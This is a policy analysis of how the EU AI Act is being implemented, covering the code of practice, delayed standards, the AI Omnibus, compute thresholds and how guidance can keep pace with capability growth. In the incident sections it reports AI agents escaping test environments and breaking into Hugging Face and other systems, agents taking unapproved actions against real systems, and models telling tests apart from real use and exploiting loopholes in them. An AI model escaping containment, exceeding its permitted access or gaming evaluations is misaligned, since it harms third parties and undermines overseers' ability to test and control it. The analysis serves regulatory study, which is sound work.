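Published accounts disagree about whether following the code creates a presumption of conformity. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopaedia article, says that regulators will assume that a company following the code meets the corresponding legal requirements.

Providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but following a code does not give them a presumption of conformity. Article 53(4), which appears with the 2026 changes on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, provides that presumption only for standards. The legislators confirmed this in the recitals of the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), where they wrote that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The code's own list of objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu,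 includes an acknowledgement that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

Suppose a developer carefully follows the code's safety chapter, but the AI Office still thinks the developer underestimated a risk. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the AI Office would have to overcome a legal presumption in the developer's favour. With the code, the developer can only offer the fact that it followed the code as evidence, and the AI Office can weigh that evidence and still find a breach.

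Signing still has advantages. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own method of complying and can expect more requests for information. Since the Commission hasn't asked anyone to write a standard for general-purpose models, the code is the only common route to compliance.

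### Due dates and deliveries

The table shows when each text was due and when it arrived. If the legislators set no deadline for a text, the table instead gives the date when the rules it explains began to apply.

| Text | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | Prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 | 4 February 2025, two days after |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025, ten weeks late |
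| Guidelines on general-purpose models | Duties applied from 2 August 2025 | 18 July 2025, two weeks before |
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | One in October 2026; the others were still in development |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Not on time |
| Standards for general-purpose models | No date, because the Commission has not requested any | None |
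| Joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR | No date in the Act | Not among the texts that the Board announced up to September 2026 |

The dates for the standards come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. The one finished standard covers quality management, meaning how an AI supplier organises its work. The seller of CV software still has no published standard for testing accuracy.

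The first three texts arrived close to their dates, and the Commission or its AI Office controlled the timetable for all of them. CEN and CENELEC, by contrast, need many outside experts to agree and face few consequences for being late. But control of the timetable doesn't fully explain the delays, since the Commission also missed the deadline for its own guidelines on high-risk systems.

Even the texts published on schedule left companies little time. Model developers had two weeks to read the guidelines on general-purpose models before their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate only the day before. This was tolerable because the AI Office could not enforce the duties for another year.

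The seller of CV software would probably benefit most from the joint guidelines. CVs contain personal data, so the seller and its customers must follow both laws, and one text could help them by explaining, for example, how far an assessment made under one law counts for the other.

### How the missing standards changed the law

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By autumn 2025 it was clear that companies would have to meet them without standards, and in November the Commission proposed to postpone them. The EU adopted the AI Omnibus, which postponed the duties, on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply.

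In the recitals, the legislators say that standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities were all late, and conclude that companies would face much higher costs if they had to comply before these were ready. The Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies failed to deliver, but the legislators list those as late too.

The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, schools or credit scoring. For AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once the standards were ready, and by these two dates at the latest. The legislators kept only the dates, so companies can plan for a fixed day, but the standards may again not be ready by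 then.

A transitional rule gives the postponement a lasting effect. A seller that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A firm that starts selling its CV software in November 2027 therefore gains much more than a month without those duties. But software changes constantly, so the firm will need to know whether retraining the program on new CVs is a significant change.

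The legislators also set new deadlines for guidance. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with product safety laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring a high-risk system after it is sold. Companies will have three months between the second deadline and the date the December rules apply.

Public bodies and some companies will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. The Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026, well ahead of schedule. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that organisations could also volunteer to try out the template. Such trials test clarity better than a consultation does, and the Board could do the same with its own templates.

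The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and make it valid throughout the EU. The legislators reasoned that a code has too little legal effect to need such approval. The Commission now only publishes its view on whether a code is adequate.

They also added a ninth prohibited practice, which takes effect in December 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The guidelines on prohibited practices were written almost two years before that date, for the original eight practices.

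### The first requests for information

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It first used them on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. According to a Chinese commentary on the news site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), more than 30 providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published the full list.

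The best account from the providers' side is Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found the AI Office very cooperative until August. Mätzler did not consider its requests simple, although they were titled "Simple request for information". They showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have checked whether their model counts as general-purpose and whether it carries systemic risk, written the documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Companies outside the EU should also have appointed a representative. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their safety duties.

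This resembles one of the Board's coordinated enforcement rounds, but the AI Office is more likely to get answers because it wrote to a few dozen companies, most with large legal departments, and the Act obliges them to cooperate.

The AI Office also set up a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. A start-up can use that channel to report a supplier that won't explain what its model can't do. The insurer that must check under the GDPR how a developer trained its model has no equivalent channel.

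### Explaining Commitment 8

The code itself soon needed explaining. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to read Commitment 8, which is about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

Commitment 8 has three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the system works. In a typical company, these might go to a board committee, the managers who develop the models, a chief risk officer and the internal auditors. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

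The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure through its wording, purpose and surrounding law, much as a court would, and compares it with practice in other industries where mistakes can kill people. It ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

A checklist is more useful to a compliance officer than the bare commitment, and it appeared well before the first review of the code. The drawback is that the number of documents keeps growing. A developer that wants to know who should be responsible for its model's risks now reads Article 55 of the Act, then the code, then a report on one of the code's commitments, and still has no guarantee. Readers of the Board's texts on legitimate interests have had a similar experience.

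### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and accessed the systems of three organisations without permission.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the episode to argue for stronger duties to share information. OpenAI did also inform the AI Office.

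The two companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent its own questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed this in Dublin in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting, the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

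No formal investigation had opened by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing separate investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If an investigation finds a breach, the fine can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

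A separate OpenAI incident exposed a gap in the code. OpenAI filed a report with the EU about agents that had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Signatories must report a cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Nothing was stolen and nobody demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. The 2027 review could add a category for such cases to help regulators learn about failures early.

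### Whether the Act covers testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before the model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether this exclusion protects OpenAI and Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and this is now the most important open question about the Act's scope.

The wording gives the companies a strong argument. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, and the duties in the code's safety chapter fall on providers, meaning firms that put a model on the market. OpenAI has said that an unreleased internal research model played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The Huxiu commentary calls this a structural gap, because the legislators had finished products in mind and the danger came from a model still in the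 laboratory.

However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that nobody was sure how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be contained. Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather reliable data. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. On a literal reading, the Act may therefore not cover a company whose agents break out by accident, even though it covers one that plans a trial with real users.

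Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. A recital of the Act partly supports this. It suggests that a company's own model can be exempt if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products would probably count as essential to providing them.

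The Commission's safest argument may be narrower than either of these. The agents in the Hugging Face case used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI had a duty to assess and reduce its risks. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had done so, and would not need to decide anything about laboratory models. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is broader, and a court would be more likely to doubt it.

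Bastians and Herbosch (2026) similarly conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the next company in its position may not have to.

The exemption can also be too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that academics may lose the exemption when they publish their code and models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, as they usually do. A doctoral student who uploads a small model could then have duties that a company avoids by not releasing a far more powerful one.

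The Commission could explain how it interprets the Act in a guideline, probably within months. But it would be interpreting the law while preparing a case that depends on that interpretation, and a guideline can't extend the Act to activities that the legislators excluded. A formal decision against a company would take longer but could lead to a firm answer, because the company could challenge it directly in the EU courts. Meta could not directly challenge the Board's opinion on consent or pay. Some lawmakers are asking whether the Act needs changing.

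### Pace and resources

Campaigners want the AI Office to do more, and sooner. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) called for full enforcement of the Act and the code. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the AI Office to follow up its requests for information by using all its powers as needed, including testing models itself, fining companies and taking models off the market.

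The signatories' most practical demand is that the EU be able to check what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computation they used in training or how a model did in a safety test. The Act's strictest duties rest on these declarations. Reliance on self-reporting was also a weakness of the Board's questionnaires, but the AI Office at least has the power to evaluate a model, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

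Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the institutions can regulate agents effectively. They argue that the legislators designed the Act for systems that stay much the same after release, whereas an agent can plan, use tools and behave in ways nobody foresaw. They see three institutional weaknesses. Companies have a lot of influence over the standards and codes that bind them. Supervision is split between the AI Office and national authorities, which could slow the response when an agent causes trouble. Governments also struggle to hire the technical experts they need. Two of the three work at The Future Society, so their article and the open letter are not independent of each other.

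For companies, the problem is more one of uncertainty. Meta objected that the code went beyond the law, and Mätzler's account suggests that some providers had expected the cooperative phase to last longer. A company that signed the code in 2025 may also find it unfair if the AI Office starts an investigation from documents the company provided voluntarily. But if companies could avoid investigation by disclosing information, the AI Office could hardly act on anything they disclosed.

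The AI Office has been quick by the Board's standards. It sent its first requests 22 days after it gained enforcement powers, and within about three months it was questioning two companies in detail about particular incidents. The Board's taskforce on ChatGPT took 13 months to publish preliminary views. But almost five months after OpenAI's disclosure, nobody outside the Commission knew whether the Act covered what had happened. The advisory bodies are even slower. The Advisory Forum, which brings companies and campaign groups together, held only its second meeting in November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. Its members were still discussing whether to work on AI agents or AI companions.

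The legislators seem to share the worry about resources. The Omnibus gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. One of its recitals says the Commission should give the AI Office enough money and permanent staff with technical expertise to do its work in reasonable time. A recital doesn't oblige anyone to provide the money, and this one leaves the EU's budget procedure unaffected. Staffing at the European Data Protection Board's secretariat has already fallen behind the workload.

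## Writing AI guidance when capabilities are uncertain

The Board needs some thirty authorities to agree before it can tell millions of controllers, from hospitals to gyms, what the GDPR requires. The GDPR's basic concepts change slowly, and lawyers were already arguing about the meaning of "personal data" under the 1995 directive. The AI Office decides alone on general-purpose models, and in August 2026 it could write to more than thirty of their developers at the same time. But those developers replace their products within months. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, added results for three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4) between early February and mid-April 2026, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

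### Which of the Board's problems carry over

Countries are likely to disagree much less about general-purpose models than about personal data, because only the AI Office enforces the rules for models. A developer's main risk is therefore that the office will change its position. It may well do so, since the Commission's guidelines on these models are non-binding and, according to Digital Policy Alert, subject to review.

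However, the GDPR still applies to the same companies. If a firm trains a model on scraped posts, the AI Office oversees the model's risks and national data protection authorities oversee the use of personal data, so a dispute like the one over Meta's AI training could happen again.

A regulator with a small audience can also advise companies directly. The AI Office could answer thirty developers one at a time faster than it could write a guideline. But insurers that buy models and start-ups that build on them would never see those answers, so the AI Office still has reason to publish its interpretations.

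Disagreement between countries is a problem again with high-risk systems, because national authorities will supervise most of them. Suppose a Spanish firm sells an agent for sorting email and booking meetings, and a recruiter in Denmark tells it to pick 20 people from 600 job applications. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The Spanish authority might treat this agent as an office tool and the Danish one might treat it as recruitment software, while the AI Office supervises the underlying model. The Commission's guidelines on classification should help, but the Commission missed its deadline for them, and even the draft is dated 19 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

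The two laws may also differ in how far a regulator's mistakes spread. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposing views. One is that firms that rebuilt their databases for the GDPR had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the fuller paperwork only for Europe. The other is that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that signed the code will follow them worldwide. Each view could be right about different chapters of the code, in which case a badly designed documentation form would waste time only in Europe, but a badly designed safety measure would also affect users in countries such as Brazil and Kenya.

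Delay will probably be a bigger problem for the AI Office than it has been for the Board. The anonymisation opinion lasted twelve years because the question stayed much the same, even when the courts answered it differently, but guidance on what AI agents can do would be useless after that long.

### What a delay costs

If a measure of AI capability doubles every d months and a regulator takes L months to turn a draft into a final text, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. For the three recent guidelines that the Board has finished, L was 6, 12 and 15 months.

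METR's "time horizon" can supply d. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a job that would take a newly hired programmer two hours, though the model usually works several times faster. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using more tasks, it estimated the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024 (METR, 2026).

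| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 4.4 times |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 11 times |
| 4 months (a round figure) | 2.8 times | 8 times | 13.5 times |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 4.1 times | 17 times | 35 times |

If the 89-day trend held and the AI Office took as long to produce a final text as the Board did on blockchain, the models on sale at publication would have a horizon about 35 times as long as that of the models the drafters had in mind. A larger increase has already happened. METR puts the horizon of an early version of GPT-4, from March 2023, at three and a half minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at five hours and twenty minutes. That ninetyfold increase took less time than the Board took to produce a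 first draft on web scraping after ChatGPT's release.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons. On the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human timings, such as leaving out people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The formula uses only the doubling time, so errors of this kind barely affect the table.

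A bigger difficulty is that a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon 17 times as long in the table does not mean that a model is 17 times as capable.

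METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can mark the results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI use inside their own companies. He found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A regulator who relied on the benchmark would therefore prepare for agents that companies don't have yet. But if the gap stayed at 33 times, growth at the 89-day rate would bring companies to today's extrapolated horizon in about fifteen months, so guidance that looked premature in draft could be timely when it came out. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would give regulators longer.

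The measure is becoming less reliable as models improve. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its readings above 16 hours are unreliable, because it has too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Regulators most need good figures for the newest models, which are the hardest to measure.

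Some guidance stays valid as AI capabilities grow. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative whatever its model can do. The five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, the form for documenting a model and the advice on who inside a company should own its risks would all still apply after capabilities had doubled several times. So would most of what the Board has written about fines, cookie banners and fees for users who refuse tracking.

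Guidance goes out of date fastest when it depends on what a model can or can't do. Suppose a regulator advises employers to have a person check every piece of work an agent produces. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that early in 2026 agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A manager can easily check that much work. Once agents hand in two days' work at a time, either checking it uses up most of what the agent saves, or people sign off on work that nobody has read. As the length of the tasks agents can do doubles, the advice keeps working until the output becomes too long to check, then fails abruptly, and nobody can say in advance which month that will happen.

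### Counting computation

When regulators can't measure a danger directly, they often measure something related that is easier to count. The AI Act's legislators chose the amount of computation used in training. If a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk, and its developer has the duties in the code's safety chapter. This threshold is simple to apply because the developer knows the number before the model is finished and can't easily argue about it. Tests of what the model can do come later and leave more room for dispute.

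However, the legislators chose the figure in 2023. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to pass it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Many of those will be well behind the best, so a threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models will cover a large part of the industry. France and Germany had been asking for a higher threshold since at least July 2025 to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

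The threshold also misses models that it ought to catch. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one (distillation) and get much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already listed distillation, more efficient training and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) among the things that undermine compute thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come after the initial training, partly from letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. That extra computation doesn't count towards the training total because it happens each time somebody uses the model. Xavier concludes that rules tied to a single input such as training scale are likely to be incomplete.

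The threshold covers mediocre large models and misses capable small ones. Raising it would exempt more models of both kinds, and lowering it would cover more of both. Experts including Yoshua Bengio have suggested revising the threshold and letting companies prove that their model doesn't deserve the label. That would help with the large models. To cover the small ones, the Commission would have to designate them individually, which requires staff who can identify them and criteria for judging them.

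The Commission can change the threshold without going back to Parliament for a new law. Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. But nobody has defined "necessary", and by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change. It had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission therefore planned to review the threshold before working on the criteria that could correct the errors it produces.

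Schwab and colleagues note that California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model under California's law.

Measuring capability directly would also cause problems. Suppose the Commission had decided in 2025 that any model with a METR time horizon above three hours carried systemic risk. GPT-5 scored 138 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and 214 minutes on the revised set, so it would have crossed the threshold because METR changed the test, even though the model was the same. The uncertainty range for the second score runs from just under two hours to eight, so OpenAI could reasonably have contested either result.

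### A protein model that speaks no language

The compute threshold was reasonable when legislators chose it but has become less suitable since. The Commission's other main test may have been too narrow from the start.

A model must count as general-purpose before it can count as a systemic risk. Under the indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission reasoned that no other kind of output gives a model as wide a range of abilities as language, because people use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It gave chess and weather models as examples that are not general-purpose.

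EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 model designs proteins. A scientist gives it part of a protein's chemical sequence, shape or function, and it fills in the rest. The smallest of its three versions is free to download from Hugging Face. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) puts ESM3's training at about 10²⁴ operations, which is about ten times the Commission's compute threshold. But ESM3 produces proteins, so it probably fails the language test, in which case the duties to assess and reduce dangerous uses don't apply.

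Qureshi and colleagues think they should. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They stress that these ratings are their own judgement, based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger, since an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to use them.

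The exclusion of ESM3 from the guidelines matters for later models even if ESM3 itself turns out to be fairly harmless. The Act leaves more room to include such models. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters as showing significant generality if they were trained on large amounts of data, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Another recital mentions models that make it easier to develop weapons. An annex requires the Commission to consider a model's types of input and output, and lists biological sequences as an example. But the Act does not specify whether a model that does many different things within one science has enough "generality", and the Commission resolved the question by excluding such models.

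The possible remedies differ mainly in speed and reach. The Commission could designate ESM3 directly, but it would first have to classify the model as general-purpose, which would go against the general approach of its own guidelines. It could also rewrite the guidelines without anyone else's consent. Simply dropping the language test would risk covering large weather models, so Qureshi and colleagues suggest, as one option, testing whether a model can do a wide range of tasks within its field. The legislators could let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, which would be the most thorough but slowest solution. Export controls could restrict sales abroad but wouldn't stop somebody inside the EU from using the model. Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation now, together with new guidelines.

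The Board's pseudonymisation draft had a similar fault. The Commission's guidelines allow case-by-case assessment, so the Commission can still treat ESM3 as an exception. But a biology start-up that reads the guidelines' examples will conclude that it doesn't need to do anything, and that will probably be true until the examples change.

### Review dates, triggers and expiry dates

A regulator that expects its guidance to become outdated can decide in advance when to review it. The AI Office, for example, must review the code of practice at least every two years. In two years, a capability measure would grow elevenfold if it doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every four. Under the quarterly cycle that Xavier recommends for public bodies, the measure would less than double between reviews at either rate.

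Reviews take staff, however. The Board listed 64 texts in June 2026, and reviewing each one every two years would mean 32 reviews a year, more than four times the number of texts it published in 2025. Fixed review dates also need someone to enforce them, as the American air quality reviews showed.

The AI Office is better placed for frequent reviews because it has fewer texts, and it has shown that it can work quickly. In April 2025 it consulted companies and others on a working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), and the Commission published the final guidelines on general-purpose models three months later. The consultation was substantive, since the Commission had changed its position on several points by then, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) sets out. The guidelines include a section on reviewing and updating them (copy published by PPC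 Land, 2025). If the Commission took three months again to revise the text, a measure that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 1.7 in the meantime.

A regulator can review its guidance often but change it rarely. It can also apply a change only to models whose training starts afterwards, unless the danger is urgent. Both measures would help with an objection developers may raise, that they can't plan around rules that might change every quarter, particularly when training a model takes months.

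Regulators can review guidance in response to events as well as on set dates. The Board's experience is discouraging, since even new court rulings on the right of access had not led it to announce a revision of its guidelines by September 2026. An event that triggers a review therefore needs to come with a deadline for the regulator to respond. In American transport law, when the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, recommends a change, the Department of Transportation must answer in writing within 90 days, even if it refuses.

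For AI, the trigger could be an incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, or a test result. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents had taken unapproved actions against real systems and people. It counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Xavier would go further and have stricter controls, including independent review or suspension, start automatically once an agreed event occurs.

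An incident can trigger a review only if the regulator hears about it. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the AI Act, which found that neither law requires companies to report near misses or counts related small incidents together. A company that knows a report will start a review also has a reason to describe the event as minor.

Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Results from one setting may also not hold in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an office vending machine run by Anthropic's model Claude. The first attempt lost money, and a later one with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO" went much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away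 a games console and ordered live fish. The AI Office could sensibly let a bad test result bring a review forward, but it should not let a good one cancel the next scheduled review.

An expiry date is stricter, because the text lapses unless somebody renews it. The GDPR's three-month emergency measures work like this, but the Board's guidelines last until it replaces them. The US Food and Drug Administration tied the expiry of many of its pandemic guidance documents to the end of the official health emergency. When the emergency ended in May 2023, the agency let some lapse and kept others for another 180 days while it decided what to do with them.

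That worked partly because the old rules were still there to go back to. If the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models lapsed with no replacement, a small developer would have only the Act to rely on. Legislators might then postpone the Act's duties, as they did with the high-risk rules. A milder version would keep an old text available but mark it as unconfirmed after, say, eighteen months, so that companies would know the regulator no longer vouched for the passages on what models can do.

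### Versions, annexes and case digests

A lawyer who had advised a client on the draft of the Board's blockchain guidelines could use the tracked-changes copy to find the new points in an hour. METR also makes changes to its measurements easy to trace. It numbers its versions, publishes old and new results side by side, and keeps a dated log, which includes a March 2026 correction of its own mistake. If regulators ever tie a duty to such a measure, they will have to name the version, or companies won't know which result counts.

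Companies need time to keep up with frequent new versions of guidance. A large developer has staff for this, but a start-up with six employees might have to choose between reading the latest version and fixing its product. Companies also need to know which version an authority will apply to something they did last year. The AI Office could follow the Board's draft on anonymisation and let old assessments stand in most cases, but not when a safety test turns out to have missed a serious danger.

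Regulators can give people less to read by keeping duties in the law and putting the parts that change, such as numbers, tests and examples, in an annex. The Board can redesign its common form for impact assessments, for example, without changing the GDPR's duty to carry out the assessment. In Britain, Parliament put online platforms' duties on illegal content in the Online Safety Act 2023 and left the recommended measures to codes of practice by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom published its first codes on illegal content in December 2024 and proposed additions in June 2025.

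The risk is that important decisions end up in the annex, where few people look. The technical-looking figure of 10²⁵ determines which companies have the Act's strictest duties, so France and Germany care about it. Companies have the most time and expertise for such details, so they are likely to have the most influence over them. In Britain, the government has to lay Ofcom's codes before Parliament, which slows them down but makes someone elected responsible for them. A regulator could at least publish who asked for each change to an annex. It also has to keep updating the annex, which will otherwise become outdated as fast as a law.

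Published digests of past cases cope best with change, because each case is tied to a date. If the AI Office reported that in September 2026 it had accepted a certain set of tests for a certain kind of model, nobody would take that as a promise about the models of 2028, but developers could still learn a lot from the reasoning. The Board's digest on the right of access is a useful example to follow.

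The AI Office would find it harder than the Board to compile a case digest. The Board could draw on the decisions of some thirty authorities, and most of the companies involved were unknown to readers. There are only thirty or so AI developers, so readers could easily identify a company even without its name, and a description detailed enough to be useful may reveal how the company protects its model. The AI Office will also have few finished cases for some years, and it can't easily comment on investigations it may be about to open. It would have to begin with short summaries of companies' questions and its answers, leaving out the details of how they protect their models. It should include the answers that went against the company. If the digest contained only approvals, developers would learn what they can get away with, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the AI Office ever refuses.

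### Leaving the largest risks to legislators

All of these methods assume that a regulator can correct a mistake once it notices one. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to undo, and most guidance is easy to undo. A mistake by the Board about cookie banners means that people see some misleading banners until it changes the text. But corrected guidance may come too late if the AI Office is wrong about which models help people make biological weapons. The Office also can't recall a model like EvolutionaryScale's free one, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep it.

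Guidance is also non-binding and the code of practice is voluntary, which makes them a questionable basis for preventing a catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22% of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law. Europe is still ahead of most places, since none of the other jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with AI were almost four times as common as prohibitions on what a system may be able to do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. On this view, legislators should decide which abilities are unacceptable and who may stop a release, and accept political responsibility for those decisions. Courts could then review a binding decision directly, which they refused to do for the Board's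 opinion on paying to avoid tracking.

Legislators can get things wrong as well, and their mistakes are harder to change. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The compute threshold that legislators wrote into the Act, for example, was out of date within about two years. The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, doubts that countries without leading AI developers can control those developers by law. He thinks enforcement against them is politically fragile and that these countries should concentrate on how people use AI.

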